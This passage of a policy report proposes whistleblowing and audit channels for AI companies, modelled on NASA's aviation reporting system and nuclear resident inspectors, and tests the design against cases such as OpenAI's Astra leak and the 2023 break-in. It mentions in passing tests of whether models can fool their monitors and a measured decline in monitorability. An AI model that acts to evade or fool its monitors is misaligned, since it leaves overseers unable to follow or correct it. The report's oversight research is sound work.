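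Deadlines also mattered. Because Maguire missed one, Congress had something specific to ask about, whereas the Pentagon's inspector general could take two years to confirm Drake's concerns without anyone outside noticing the delay. OpenAI's promise to update employees within 30 days may help the person who made a report, but it does not alert outsiders if the company does nothing.

Protection from reprisal was poor whether or not a channel worked, so it does not explain why some succeeded and others failed. Atkinson lost his job after a complaint that reached Congress, and Korbak lost his after an investigation that reached the public, though the reason for Korbak's dismissal remains in dispute. Even when a channel delivers a warning, reprisal can discourage other employees from using it. This effect is hard to measure because nobody counts the employees who decided not to write to an inspector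 general or answer an evaluator's question.

Five prominent cases also leave out warnings that the channels resolved without publicity. If an engineer reports a dangerous flaw and her manager fixes it the same afternoon, neither has any reason to call a newspaper. Internal channels may work well for problems that managers want to solve. The known failures mostly involve warnings that managers had reason to resist, and employees still cannot raise such warnings confidentially with most of OpenAI's new assessors.

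## A design for authorized channels

A channel for warnings that managers resist needs a recipient those managers do not control and a deadline that outsiders can monitor. One way to provide both is to combine a government office that takes employees' reports with outside auditors who work inside each company, and to require both to publish their conclusions. Most parts of this design are already used in aviation or nuclear power, or have been proposed for AI. Any rule or deadline below without a cited source is this report's own proposal, which nobody has tested.

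### Who receives each kind of secret

In this design, an *embedded auditor* is an outside evaluator who works on the company's premises with access similar to an employee's. A *cleared reviewer* is one of the few auditors or officials whom the government has vetted to see secret methods. The regulator is whichever agency enforces AI safety law.

| Kind of secret | Who receives it | Deadline | What the public must get |
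|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No one; auditors test the model on the company's own servers | Testing starts on the first day of internal deployment | The auditors' statement on whether they had enough access |
| Method secrets | Cleared reviewers only, for methods that could weaken oversight or add a dangerous ability | Before the company uses a model built with the method | The effect on safety, without the method's name or details |
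| Capability information | Embedded auditors and the regulator, then the public | Auditors and regulator: at each major internal update, and at least every 90 days. Public: 30 days later | Rounded test results and a comparison with the company's public models |
| Conduct information | The public by default | Regulator: 72 hours for a serious incident. Public: 30 days | An account of the decision or incident, with a list of what the company withheld and why |

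Charnock and colleagues suggest the 90-day interval for reporting internal models' benchmark scores. They would publish only summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. Their list of useful disclosures includes how long models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether testers have tried to make the model fool its monitors. If a company disclosed, for example, that experts review 40% of those changes, legislators would learn a lot from a figure that is almost useless to a thief.

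Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by the work it does, such as research or training other models, even if the company also sells it. This definition is sensible because a company could otherwise escape the reporting rules by offering customers a limited version.

If information about a company's conduct is public by default, the company has to justify keeping any of it secret. The default would cover safety decisions, incidents, safety promises and standard employment contracts. Drafts, messages and meeting notes would be open to auditors but not to the public, so that staff would keep writing down their doubts. A company could permanently remove an employee's name from published records, and could withhold the details of an unrepaired flaw for up to 90 days.

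### An office for employees' reports

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a close call that the airline discussed only internally. That December, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia in similar circumstances, killing all 92 people aboard. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists both events in the history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has taken confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others since 1976.

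NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. The FAA recognized that its own power to punish people would discourage them from trusting the programme, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from a pilots' association. The procedure, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out along with NASA's briefing, works like this:

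1. A pilot who has taken a wrong turn near a runway files a report. The form includes a strip with the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and may phone the pilot with questions.
3. NASA returns the strip with a time stamp, keeps no copy of it, removes identifying details from the report and destroys the original.
4. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an anonymous alert to someone who can fix it. Selected reports also go into a public database.
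5. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it imposes no fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot filed within 10 days, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the past five years.

The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, and NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. The FAA wrote in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. By December 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted "X" on a confusing stretch of pavement, though NASA cannot order such repairs.

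An AI office could copy much of this. It should be separate from the agency that fines companies, and its staff should include people who have trained and tested large models, just as NASA employs pilots, controllers and mechanics. Congress has set up reporting procedures before, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that federal railway and trucking laws direct agencies to create a process for reporting security problems.

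The office should never require an employee to copy a document. AI companies log who opens which files, so an engineer who downloads an incident report and then writes to the government may identify herself. She could instead use her own phone to tell the office which report to look for, and the office could ask the embedded auditors to find it. The auditors would already be reading hundreds of documents, so one more request would reveal little.

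The comparison with aviation fails in two ways. Pilots mostly report mistakes and hazards that their employers have little reason to hide, but the AI office would also receive reports of decisions that executives want to protect. The engineer also needs protection from her employer more than from a regulator. The office should not copy NASA's rule of forwarding reports of crimes with names attached, because a company's crimes are among the things she ought to report.

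Anonymity is also much easier to provide in aviation. NASA received an average of 8,841 reports a month in 2023, so removing a pilot's name from a report usually hides who wrote it. If only 12 people at an AI company know about an alarming test result, their managers can guess from a report's content who wrote it.

### Auditors inside the company

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at American nuclear plants in 1978. In December 2022, it reported having about 150 of these resident inspectors, with at least two at every plant. They visit control rooms, read logbooks, watch repairs and check that the operator has fixed known problems. They also take safety complaints directly from the plant's employees.

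Federal regulations make it practical for plant employees to talk to inspectors. Each plant must provide a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear the inspector's visitors, according to FindLaw. Inspectors get the same immediate access as regular employees, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Apollo Research has much less freedom to talk to OpenAI's staff.

Embedded AI auditors should have the same rights as nuclear inspectors, plus access to internal messages and incident reports. There is some evidence that this kind of access is useful. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

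A nuclear inspector has some advantages over an AI auditor. Nuclear plants need a licence and must meet detailed federal safety rules, while AI developers need no licence and experts disagree about what would make a model safe. An AI company can also replace its main internal model within months, whereas a plant changes slowly. Finally, remembering the position of a valve wouldn't let an inspector help anyone build a reactor, but an auditor who remembers a training method could help a rival, so only cleared reviewers should see methods.

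Auditors would also need to check both whether a company follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, call these compliance reviews and adequacy reviews. A company with a weak framework could easily pass a compliance review. Their most thorough option for compliance reviews is an annual review with a public summary and a detailed private report for key stakeholders. Embedded auditors should publish every quarter, because a company could deploy and retire an internal model between yearly summaries.

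The company would have 14 days to request cuts before the auditors published. The cuts could cover methods, names and unfixed flaws, but not conclusions. The published version would mark each cut and state whether it affected the findings, as METR's reviews of Anthropic already do. If the company and the auditors disagreed about a cut, the government office would decide within a week.

### Interviews and written rules

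Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior managers, although employees may also censor themselves. Baker and colleagues consider staff interviews a simple way to check compliance with international AI rules, because inconsistent answers can reveal a violation. They warn that the value of interviews depends on the interviewers' ability to spot lies.

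Choosing interviewees at random would make it safer for employees to tell auditors about dangers. Suppose auditors interview 60 of a company's 1,000 technical staff each quarter and ask everyone the same questions. If 12 people know about a hidden danger, the auditors have about a 53% chance of interviewing at least one of them in a quarter and a 95% chance over a year. If each of the 12 has an even chance of mentioning the danger when interviewed, the auditors have about a 77% chance of hearing about it within a year. Managers would know that the auditors had held 240 interviews, but not who had reported the danger.

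The interviews need limits, or an employee could give away a training recipe while trying to help. Employees should be free to discuss what a model did, what tests showed and what managers decided. If a full answer would reveal a secret method, the employee would say so, and a cleared reviewer would continue the conversation.

Every company should write down its rules for contact with evaluators and give them to its staff and the auditors. The rules would list the subjects that employees can discuss without asking permission, and any change would apply only to later conversations. A company that disciplined someone over contact with an evaluator would have to give its reasons in writing and let an outside arbitrator check them. OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak might then have been about whether a particular message broke a particular rule, and an arbitrator could have read both.

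Aviation offers a good way to handle honest mistakes. In the earlier example, an engineer's chart of monitor failures also revealed how often the company had retrained the model. Under a rule like the one for pilots, if she reported the error within 10 days, the auditor would delete the retraining figures and the company could not punish her. As with pilots, the rule would not protect someone who revealed the information deliberately.

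### When nobody acts

Fixed deadlines helped the Ukraine complaint reach Congress in 2019, so reports to the AI office should have them too.

- *Day 0:* The employee sends a report and gets a time-stamped receipt.
- *Within five working days:* Two technical specialists read it. If the danger is imminent, they question the company the same day.
- *Day 14:* The office decides whether the report is credible, which is how long an intelligence agency's inspector general has. If it is, the office questions the company without revealing who reported the problem.
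- *Day 60:* The office publishes a short notice for every credible report. It describes the kind of danger and states whether the company has fixed it, disputes it or failed to answer.
- *Day 90:* If nobody has taken appropriate action, and the employee still has good grounds to believe the danger is real, she may go to the press with conduct and capability information and keep her legal protection. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has a similar rule, usually after three months.

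An employee could go public at once if the danger was imminent and the office was unlikely to act in time. She could never give a reporter model weights, and she would lose her protection if she disclosed a method she could have left out.

The office should also publish quarterly counts for each company of the reports it received, the reports it found credible, the reports that led to a fix, and the people who complained of retaliation. It could print "fewer than five" for very small numbers so that managers could not work out who had written. A count of zero might mean that staff had nothing to report or that they were afraid to report it, and the random interviews would help to show which. NASA's figures suggest that a low share of reports leading to action would not by itself mean that the office was failing.

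### Announcing a finding without the method

AI companies and the US government have announced a dangerous discovery while keeping the details secret. On December 2, 2026, three US agencies said that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat." Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

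The companies advised people to switch to newer "post-quantum" encryption standards that do not share the weaknesses, and moved up their own switch to the first half of 2027. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. Even this limited announcement is an idea hazard, because codebreakers elsewhere now know that there is something to find. Making it was still reasonable, since replacing encryption takes a long time and few organizations would hurry without being told why.

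The secrecy had drawbacks, which Soghoian (2026) described in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* the day before the companies' statement. One software engineer inferred from official guidance that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used kind of encryption. The security expert Bruce Schneier said that a source he considered reliable had told him one such curve was broken. As Soghoian understood it, specialists who knew the truth had promised not to talk. Soghoian feared that people would panic and rush upgrades that knock out important systems.

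Official messages were also confusing. On the day that the three agencies played down the immediate danger, one of them, the NSA, called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). A threat can be serious without being immediate, so both statements can be true, but a hospital's IT manager could easily have seen only one of them.

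Under the routing table, the companies would have published how many days they waited before telling the government about the weaknesses. They say that they reported them "promptly" but withhold the exact timeline of the discoveries. The length of the delay is conduct information, and they could disclose it without giving the dates. The announcement would also have included a date for deciding whether to name the algorithms. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say when the government keeps such a weakness secret, because an agency that breaks codes may want to exploit it.

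### Routing the Astra facts

The same approach would have separated the facts in the September 2026 leak about OpenAI's Astra model.

1. Before using Astra internally, OpenAI tells cleared reviewers that the model runs some of its layers repeatedly. They study the number of loops and the training recipe on OpenAI's premises.
2. When internal use begins, the auditors test how well monitors can follow Astra's reasoning. They find a steep decline since its predecessor and tell the regulator immediately.
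3. The cleared reviewers ask how easily OpenAI could increase the hidden computation, what limit it has set and who can change that limit.
4. Thirty days after the regulator receives the results, the auditors publish them in rounded form, along with the limit and a rough measure of Astra's depth, like the one OpenAI's chief scientist released after the leak.
5. The technique's name stays secret until OpenAI publishes it or the cleared reviewers agree that competitors already know it.

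If OpenAI used Astra internally for at least a month before launch, the public would have had the important facts before the leak under this design. OpenAI would probably have disclosed the decline in monitorability anyway, so the main gains would have been the limit and an independent answer about how easily the company could loop the model more.

Auditors could also have supported the agreement between companies that the leak disrupted. If two companies accepted a maximum depth, auditors at each could confirm its compliance without telling either company how the other builds its models.

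Once the leak had named the technique, outside researchers checked the claims against published work. Without the leak, they would have had to trust the auditors, and that independent criticism would have been lost. Using auditors from two organizations would help, but a few cleared people could all miss a problem that hundreds of outsiders would not.

### Three earlier leaks

The design would have worked best for the 2023 break-in at OpenAI. The theft of technical details from staff messages would have counted as a serious incident, so OpenAI would have had to tell the regulator within 72 hours and the public within 30 days. If it had kept quiet, any employee at the April 2023 staff meeting could have written to the office, and a public notice would have appeared by that June. The public learned of the break-in from a leak in July 2024, about 13 months later. People would have lost very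 little by getting the notice instead of the leak, except perhaps the sources' account of why executives had stayed silent.

OpenAI's exit agreements are a harder test of this design. Standard contracts are conduct information, so OpenAI would have been required to publish the documents that Sam Altman signed in April 2023 within a month, a year before Vox revealed them. But a company could hide such terms by leaving them out of the contracts it published. An employee would then have had to report them, and the office might have taken 60 days to publish a notice, whereas OpenAI dropped the terms within six days of Vox's first article.

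Public shame probably did more to get the contracts fixed than any deadline would have. An office might also have closed the case once it had a promise to fix them, whereas Vox kept investigating after Altman apologized.

Under this design, the public would have learned about OpenAI's shorter safety tests about as quickly as it did from the Financial Times in April 2025, but with better evidence. Embedded auditors would have seen the testing schedule for the o3 model and could have compared the tests with earlier ones. Readers would have learned whether the tests were less thorough, a claim the newspaper's eight unnamed sources could assert but not prove. However, the auditors might not have repeated some sources' claim that competition was to blame. They also could not have made OpenAI test for longer, because the design gives them no power to delay a release.

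### Capture, delay, leaks and retaliation

Auditors who work beside a company's staff every day may come to see problems as the company does. The NRC originally placed one inspector at each plant, but decided that a second was the best protection against a loss of objectivity. It also limits inspectors to seven years at a plant and discourages them from attending social events with employees. AI auditors should stay at a company for only about two years, come from at least two organizations, and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. The government should collect a fee from AI companies to pay for the auditors, so that no company can choose or dismiss its own.

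Politicians can also weaken an oversight agency. In September 2026, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately assessed how a sweeping revision of its rules, made under an executive order, would affect independent oversight. A new AI office would be more vulnerable than an agency with decades of history. Employees should therefore keep the right to report to state attorneys general and legislators, so that no single official can suppress a warning.

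Delay is a harder problem, because a company could start using a new model within the 60 days before a public notice, and a newspaper can publish an accurate story much faster. Shorter deadlines would lead the office to publish more false accusations, since it would have less time to examine logs and hear the company's side. The emergency route and the auditors' presence reduce the harm from waiting, but an employee with a serious but non-urgent warning would still wait longer than she might want.

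Reviewers could also leak or lose what they learn. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend logging every file that reviewers open, dividing duties among reviewers and keeping the most sensitive documents in supervised reading rooms. The routing table would limit the damage further, because no reviewer would hold model weights and details of methods would stay on the company's premises.

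Adding reviewers may be worth the extra risk of a leak, as the invented probabilities from the case for stopping leaks illustrate. If 50 employees know a secret and each has a 0.1% chance of wrongly disclosing it, adding ten equally careful reviewers raises the chance of a wrongful disclosure from about 4.9% to 5.8%. Suppose the secret also involves a real danger, which each employee has a 1% chance of reporting. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of reporting it, because reporting dangers is their job, adding them raises the chance of a warning from 39.5% to about 94%. The true gain would be smaller because reviewers who work together would not decide independently.

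No design can stop a manager from guessing who talked, but random interviews and reports without documents make guessing harder. Legal protection should cover every employee, contractor and outside tester, not only risk staff. The office's time-stamped receipt would help in court by proving that a report came before a dismissal. The company should have to let the employee's shares keep vesting during a retaliation case, because fear of losing them may silence people more effectively than fear of losing a salary. People in very small teams would still be taking a real risk.

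### The role of the press

This design would give reporters more material, because conduct information would be public by default and the auditors would publish every quarter. Reporters could ask why a company's staff had filed no reports in a year, or find the people affected by a decision that an official notice described in one sentence.

Leaks would also remain the last resort when the authorized channel failed. An official might suppress a report to protect a company that supplies the government's AI systems, or auditors might approve a model that many of the company's engineers considered dangerous. Lawmakers can also withhold a warning from the public, as they did with the CIA's "family jewels" in 1973. An employee who had waited 90 days for an answer would be a better source than most current leakers, because she could show the reporter a receipt and explain which officials had already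 seen her evidence.
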